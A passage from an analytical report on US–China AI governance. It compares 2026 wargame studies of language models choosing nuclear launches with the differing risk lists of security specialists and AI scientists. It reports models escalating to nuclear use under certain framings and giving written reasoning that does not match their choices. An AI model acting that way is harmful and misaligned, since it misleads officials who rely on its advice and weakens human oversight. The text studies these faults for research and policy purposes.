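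In one version, the model's side was already winning and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of the English runs, but in none of the Japanese runs. Even zero launches in 30 runs is limited reassurance, because a model that launched 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of producing that result (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04).

Touchent then kept the English prompt and added an instruction to reason in a particular language. Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English more than doubled the original rate of 40%, even though the prompt was already in English.

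Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. Neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues tested in Chinese, which would be the most useful comparison for US–China talks.

The scenario makes a launch unusually attractive because the model's leaders expect it to win, and the prompt rules out retaliation and omits civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game partly because several models refuse to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore show how models act when the question is framed to avoid that refusal. Touchent responds that the study compares languages and does not judge whether any particular launch rate is right.

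### Whether the game or the model causes escalation

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the main 2026 studies, with very different results.

| Study | Situation | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A crisis of up to 40 turns | Tactical nuclear use in 17% of cases |
| Payne, with a deadline | A crisis with a fixed end | Tactical nuclear use every time |
| Touchent | A launch guarantees victory | Launches in 93–100% of runs |
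| Jensen and colleagues | One question, with no prize for winning | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

A single figure for how often "AI" uses nuclear weapons is therefore meaningless. It depends heavily on the rules of the game.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the goal a model is given matters most in whether it escalates. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In their small wargame, two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The results of Jensen and colleagues fit this explanation, because their models also chose from a menu that included nuclear strikes but had nothing to win.

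Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training data instead. Public writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less of it covers how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so a model would learn the public version.

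Both explanations could be true, since a goal may bring out tendencies the model learned in training. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of three cases cannot settle the matter. They propose a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a menu or write their own moves.

Payne anticipated a related criticism, that the Cold War setting led the models to imitate Cold War strategy. One reply is that each model played both countries and kept its style on either side. Another is that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. The setting therefore did not fully determine how the models played, but it could still have made all three more aggressive, and only games in a different setting could rule that out.

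### What the games cannot show

Panda and Reddie mainly object that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, likewise doubts that even a model that mirrored human decisions could capture how odd people are. Payne thinks such simulations could help researchers study strategy, but only after researchers have compared them with known patterns of human reasoning.

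None of the three main 2026 studies includes that comparison. It would be hard to make, because no two countries have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, and League and Dawson note that people in wargames are themselves too inclined to act. Running a model more times does not remove its bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

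The games also leave out most of a real command system. A military would add its own instructions, documents and software to a model, and Jensen and colleagues warn that the resulting system could behave differently from the models they tested. None of these studies measured whether officials would follow a model's advice, and the harm a recommendation does depends on that response. A general might ignore an alarming recommendation, and even a mild one could be dangerous if it persuaded a president to trust a false alarm.

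These limits matter less when the purpose is to find faults in the models. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can audit. But Matlin supports using such games to stress-test models that might influence decisions. An artificial scenario is acceptable for that purpose, because changing advice after one irrelevant sentence is a fault in any scenario.

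### Research topics that already cover these faults

The scientists' documents do not discuss nuclear crises, but their research topics cover most of the faults that these games found or raised.

| Fault | Study | Research topic |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers to the same question | Jensen and colleagues | Reliability |
| Restraint that disappears with a deadline or a change of wording | Payne; Touchent | Evaluation under varied conditions |
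| Stated reasoning that does not match the choice | Payne | Whether a model's written reasoning is genuine |
| Models that escalate in response to each other | Payne | Interactions between AI agents |
| People who accept advice without scrutiny | Not tested | Human oversight |

A laboratory could work on any of these without military data, and a fix for commercial models might also work in a model that advises commanders. However, reliability research usually measures errors against a correct answer, and experts seldom agree on one in a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues scored how often the models gave consistent answers, not how often they were right, and did not say how much inconsistency would be acceptable. Researchers can make a model's advice more consistent, but governments would still have to decide whether it should ever recommend a nuclear threat.

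## Why the lists differ

The table compares the main lists and statements. "Weapons misuse" covers any use of AI to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. "In part" means that a list or statement covers a danger only in general terms or only in some of its forms. The "in part" entries are judgement calls.

| List | Year | Authors' main field | Nuclear launch | Autonomous weapons | AI advice to commanders | Weapons misuse | Loss of control |
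|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison | 2023 | Diplomacy, political science | No | No | No | In part | In part |
| IDAIS statements | 2023–26 | AI science | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Webster and Hass | 2024 | Foreign policy | Yes | In part | In part | No | No |
| Hass and Kahl | 2024 | Foreign policy, defence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sisson, with Kahl, Sun and Xiao | Undated | Foreign policy, defence | Yes | In part | In part | In part | Yes |
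| Bucknall and colleagues | 2025 | AI policy, AI science | No | No | No | Yes | In part |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | 2025 | AI policy | No | No | No | Yes | In part |
| Global Call (website examples) | 2025–26 | Civil society | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Casper and Mindermann (Singapore Consensus) | 2026 | AI science | No | In part | No | Yes | Yes |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | 2026 | Technology policy | No | No | No | Yes | In part |
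| Xiao and colleagues | June 2026 | Foreign policy, security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | July 2026 | Mixed | Yes | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Xiao | Sept 2026 | Foreign policy, security | No | No | No | Yes | In part |

In 2024, the security specialists listed nuclear launch and the AI scientists did not. The pattern is weaker in 2026. Xiao Qian contributed to a collection that includes nuclear launch, then three months later wrote an agenda that leaves it out. Nearly every list includes weapons misuse, but only one clearly includes AI advice to commanders.

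Organisers have said little in public about why they left topics out, so most of what follows is inferred from who took part, what they wrote and when they wrote it.

### Who was invited

If the lists differ because of who was invited, each list should reflect its authors' professions, and people who move between the two communities should bring their topics with them. The table fits the first prediction fairly well, and a mixed meeting also produced a mixed list. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable of 76 experts from 16 countries, according to the Global Call organisers' count. The participants discussed seven areas for red lines, including loss of control as well as lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation.

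The second prediction fails. Fu Ying is the founding chair of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, she describes that dialogue as joint research on governing AI-enabled weapons, with proposed norms such as a ban on using them against nuclear power plants and large dams. She also signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, which contain no such norms.

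The Berggruen Institute helped pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and also worked with the organisers of the Venice meeting. Its president, Dawn Nakagawa, signed the Venice statement, according to the International Dialogues on AI Safety website.

The scientists' longer documents also drew on some security expertise. The contributors to the Singapore Consensus include Neil Davison of the HD Centre, which mediates in armed conflicts, and Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which helped build the nuclear decision-making benchmark. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues list RAND and the Carnegie Endowment among the civil society reviewers.

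Arms control specialists sometimes write about topics typical of AI scientists. In February 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Chinese arms control association issued the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, which concerns non-state groups that might misuse modern biology.

The mix of people invited may still matter, because one or two security specialists among dozens of computer scientists can raise a subject and still fail to get it into the final text. But the meeting's purpose seems to matter more, since the same people and organisations produce different lists for different meetings.

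### A mandate limited to civilian or general-purpose AI

A document's mandate probably limits only what people write for that document. This fits the work of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who helped steer the Singapore Consensus and also helped draft the 2025 Rome appeal's rule against letting AI make life-or-death decisions in war.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) is a clearer case because it explains why it omits military AI. It collects public statements by prominent experts and officials in both countries about the dangers of advanced AI. The introduction includes military operations among the risks that worry experts, but the study is limited to the most powerful forms of AI and leaves military applications to future work.

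IDAIS had a similar focus. Its organisers say the Beijing meeting was about the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Software that filters radar returns does not obviously fall under that topic.

The way scientists classify risks may also affect the lists, though more subtly. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists the safety report's three categories as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Lawful military use of a model that works as intended is neither malicious use nor a malfunction. The Singapore contributors and Xiao both started from the safety report, so their outlines could easily have left out authorised military use without anyone deciding to exclude it.

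However, the mandates do not exclude every missing topic, since the stated scope of the Singapore Consensus could include general-purpose models that advise commanders.

Scientists also choose many of their own mandates, so the mandates themselves need explaining. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, comes closest to giving the scientists' reason for a separate list. It asks states to "carve out" AI safety as a field where researchers can cooperate, whatever happens in the wider competition over AI capabilities. The passage does not mention weapons, but the scientists may also have meant to keep military AI out, since military advantage is a large part of what the two countries are competing for.

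### Secrecy and legal risk

If secrecy keeps military topics off the scientists' lists, we would expect researchers to avoid subjects that require classified information and write about those they can study in the open. Several participants in US–China talks give sensitivity as a reason for choosing other topics. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) published the recommendations of a dialogue on the digital economy, whose members favoured work on topics such as AI safety and data privacy, "where national security related concerns are less sensitive".

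Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, makes the same distinction within a security list. He expects little openness about nuclear weapons in the near term and advises both countries to deepen the principle they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". He sees more room for practical work in non-military fields.

Legal risk is another plausible reason for the differences. An American who gave a Chinese colleague technical data about a weapon could break export-control law, and Chinese scientists must follow strict rules on state secrets. But the published IDAIS statements and the Singapore Consensus do not give legal risk as a reason for their scope. Casper and Mindermann recommend sharing safety research except for "sensitive intellectual property", which is mainly a commercial concern.

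The research on simulated nuclear crises is the best test of this explanation, and counts against it. Kenneth Payne, Benjamin Jensen and others did this research openly, using commercial models, some of them Chinese. The Singapore contributors cited hundreds of other studies and could have cited this work too without using secret information.

Chinese scientists can also discuss the subject in public, at least in general terms. Xinhua (2025) reported that Yi Zeng, who has signed several IDAIS statements, spoke alongside Xiao in a discussion about responsibility for battlefield decisions. Zeng talked about human responsibility and gave no technical details, but a sentence supporting human control over nuclear use would not need any.

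Biological misuse is also sensitive, yet it is near the top of the scientists' lists. In the July 2026 Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman doubted that Trump and Xi could talk about "something that sensitive". Secrecy can explain why nobody proposes joint tests of targeting software, but it is a poor explanation for leaving out a principle that both governments have already announced.

### A pledge or a research programme

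Someone who wants a pledge from two presidents will look for a promise they can make in a sentence and without giving up much, while someone who wants a research programme will look for problems that money and laboratory time can solve. If this explains the difference, the same scientists should choose different topics when they write for different readers.

Security specialists have been open about choosing topics that leaders could agree on. Webster and Hass advised the governments to concentrate on "several concrete, tractable issues" or risk creating another place to air grievances. When official talks opened in Geneva in May 2024, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended human control over nuclear weapons partly because it was easy, calling it "a low bar to clear" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*).

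The Singapore contributors, by contrast, meant their section for policymakers to guide research funding, technical standards and international coordination. A presidential promise about nuclear launch gives laboratories nothing to research. They can work on better ways to detect deception in a model, but such methods would give two presidents little to announce.

AI scientists have come closer to naming nuclear launch when addressing world leaders directly. The 2025 Rome appeal implies it, and the 2026 Rome Declaration, which AI developers helped discuss, names it explicitly. MacCarthy and Schonander support the explanation from the security side. They want officials to exchange practices without negotiating, and recommend cybersecurity and other technical risks as topics instead of a new nuclear pledge.

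This explanation does not fit the IDAIS statements, which address governments as well as researchers and propose flat prohibitions. The Beijing statement could have included a sixth red line, that no AI system should decide to launch a nuclear weapon. That would have been easier to define than "power seeking", which is one of the existing five.

The Track II group that agreed on 22 practices for testing military AI is an exception in the other direction, because it produced detailed technical guidance on a military subject. The type of product makes some topics a more natural fit, but it does not determine which topics a group chooses.

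### Different views of the greatest danger

AI scientists may think that losing control of advanced AI is a greater danger than any military use of it. In Venice, the IDAIS signatories warned that loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". Wasil and Durgin quote American and Chinese experts with similar concerns. One of them, Ya-Qin Zhang, compared AI with nuclear technology and said that humanity might have been better off not discovering uranium and radium.

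Changes in the security lists also suggest that perceived danger matters. In January 2024, Ryan Hass and Graham Webster put military uses first and did not give weapons misuse its own heading. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from May 2026, Hass and Chan treated misuse by non-state groups as the main reason for talks, because models had become powerful enough to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

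But believing that one danger is greater does not explain leaving another out entirely. Scientists who worry about loss of control have also supported work on nuclear risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025), whose president is Tegmark, published a briefing from an initiative on AI in the nuclear field. The initiative began in early 2022 and ended in December 2024 with a roundtable in Geneva for experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including military officials and AI specialists. Tegmark helped steer the Singapore Consensus, which omits this subject, while his institute was publishing on it.

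The lists are also weak evidence of how anyone ranks dangers, since none of the groups measured the dangers they list. A scientist might think nuclear war is the greater danger and still write about loss of control, because a community of specialists already works on nuclear war. This is a guess, but it fits people such as Tegmark better than the idea that they are indifferent to nuclear war.

The mandate and the wish for a research programme can probably explain most of the gap for the Singapore Consensus. They explain less about IDAIS, whose members chose their own subject and addressed governments. The most likely reason for the IDAIS gap is that members wanted to protect scientific cooperation from the wider rivalry, though the only evidence is one sentence from the Venice meeting.

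### Before and after the 2024 statement

Biden and Xi's agreement on nuclear launch cannot be the general explanation for why scientists left the subject out, because the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements had already omitted it when the presidents met in Lima in November 2024. The later IDAIS statements and both editions of the Singapore Consensus left it out too, so the agreement had no visible effect on these documents.

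Security specialists did respond to the agreement. Before it was reached, they were asking for the principle itself. A week after the Geneva talks, Harjani's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) suggested that future meetings concentrate on preserving human control over nuclear weapons. After the agreement, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called it the most significant advance in an otherwise modest process.

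The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) describes workshops whose participants noted that four of the five main nuclear states had made political statements about human control, but that there was no shared understanding of how to apply them. Participants also knew of no process or metrics for judging a proposal to add more AI to nuclear command.

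At a Pugwash conference in November 2025, Lin asked whether the phrase "in the loop", which clearly covers the launch decision, also covers the assessment of early warning (*AI and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). He gave the example of a president "informed only by screens driven by GPT". Such a president would satisfy the 2024 principle while depending on a language model for every fact.

By May 2026, CNAS (2026) was recommending that working-level experts agree on specific ways to put human control into practice. The article also proposed extending the talks to conventional weapons, which the presidents had covered in 2024 only with a general call for prudence.

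Other specialists wanted to bring in more states. Sun would extend the principle to other nuclear powers and also to other strategic systems that deter an attack, starting with unofficial talks about which systems qualify. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, suggested working through the five permanent members of the Security Council. Experts at an unofficial dialogue on strategic stability in Beijing suggested the same, according to CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supported the dialogue.

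Security lists therefore moved on to details and to involving more states, as one would expect if their authors thought the basic principle was secured. But some lists moved away from military AI altogether, which the presidents' agreement explains less convincingly. The agreement contained no specific rule on autonomous weapons, yet Xiao's September 2026 agenda leaves them out along with nuclear launch. The growing ability of commercial models to help attackers better explains the shift towards misuse.

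The agreement may also have had value that these lists do not capture. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* notes that it surprised longtime observers of US–China nuclear affairs, because Beijing had seldom been willing to discuss its nuclear posture seriously. The article suggests that the statement could make it possible to discuss other military uses of AI. That would help explain why specialists kept building on the sentence even though it required little.

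The organisers of the Global Call, one of the broader appeals, come close to treating the subject as settled, since they list the nuclear principle among existing red lines.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly went further. Its participants asked for a treaty on AI in nuclear command, and they also wanted states to give leaders more time to decide and to abandon plans that rely on launching as soon as a warning arrives. These requests address the danger of a false alarm, which human control over the final decision cannot remove by itself. AI scientists have therefore addressed nuclear command alongside people from other fields, but their own consensus documents still omit it.

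### The case for separate lists

Separate lists could protect scientific cooperation when relations between governments worsen. Xiao pointed out in September 2026 that the two governments had held no official AI talks for more than two years. In that time, IDAIS met in Venice, Shanghai and London. Fu adds that American and Chinese researchers co-wrote more AI papers between 2010 and 2021 than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

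Military topics might endanger such contacts. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the IDAIS scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials. A statement criticising China's or America's nuclear command could have made a similar meeting harder to arrange. In the June 2026 collection, Xiao warned more generally that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult if governments see every advance in AI as part of their rivalry.

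The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, however, has discussed nuclear use and autonomous weapons and has survived the same sanctions and political disputes. Fu herself cites it as evidence that exchange can persist while trust declines. The gap in official talks therefore shows that unofficial contacts are more durable than official ones, but it is weak evidence on whether civilian topics are safer than military ones.

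Privacy probably helped the dialogue last. Its members meet in private and each side releases its own reports, whereas IDAIS issues a joint public statement after each meeting. A scientist at a Chinese university may be willing to discuss nuclear warning systems privately but not to sign a public statement about them. The argument for separation is therefore stronger for signed public statements than for private meetings. However, surviving dialogues are easier to find than those that collapsed, so one long-lived example does not prove that military topics are harmless.

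### The case for a joint list

The best argument for combining the lists is that armed forces increasingly use the same kinds of AI models as everyone else. CNAS reports that American forces used AI in their campaigns against Venezuela and Iran. According to the Global Call organisers, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their companies to keep the same limits.

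Anthropic and OpenAI both had staff among the Singapore contributors. These companies help set the research agenda for civilian AI, and they are already deciding what armies may do with their models. A list that covers only civilian AI leaves out those military decisions.

The organisers of the 2026 Vatican assembly argued, in material that Clarke quotes, that the great challenges of this century "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation". Their declaration comes closest to a joint list, since it includes calls for limits on both self-improving AI and AI in nuclear command.

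The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* agrees that the two arms races should be addressed together but adds that they require different policy instruments. States can count nuclear weapons and eventually eliminate them, while AI is already part of intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. The same people should not necessarily write the rules for banks and armies, even if both use the same model. A laboratory can fix an unreliable model, but only a government can decide whether its commanders should use it.

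A joint list can also lose support because of its most ambitious item. The Rome Declaration calls for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI and the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period. No nuclear-armed state voted for the General Assembly's much milder resolution on nuclear command, so none is likely to endorse the whole declaration, even if it accepts the sentence on launch decisions. Despite its breadth, the declaration has no specific rule on autonomous weapons.

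The separation between security specialists and scientists most hinders work on AI advice to commanders. In Lin's example, a president knows only what a language model reports, which raises problems of both nuclear command and model reliability. Most security specialists have written about who makes the decision, while scientists have studied why a model's answers change but have not applied that question to a military headquarters.

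The two communities could work on this without merging their lists. The Singapore contributors could add a simulated nuclear crisis to their research on models that behave differently when tested, which would not require them to take a position on nuclear policy. Officials who have to define human control could then use the results to decide which kinds of AI advice a leader should never rely on.
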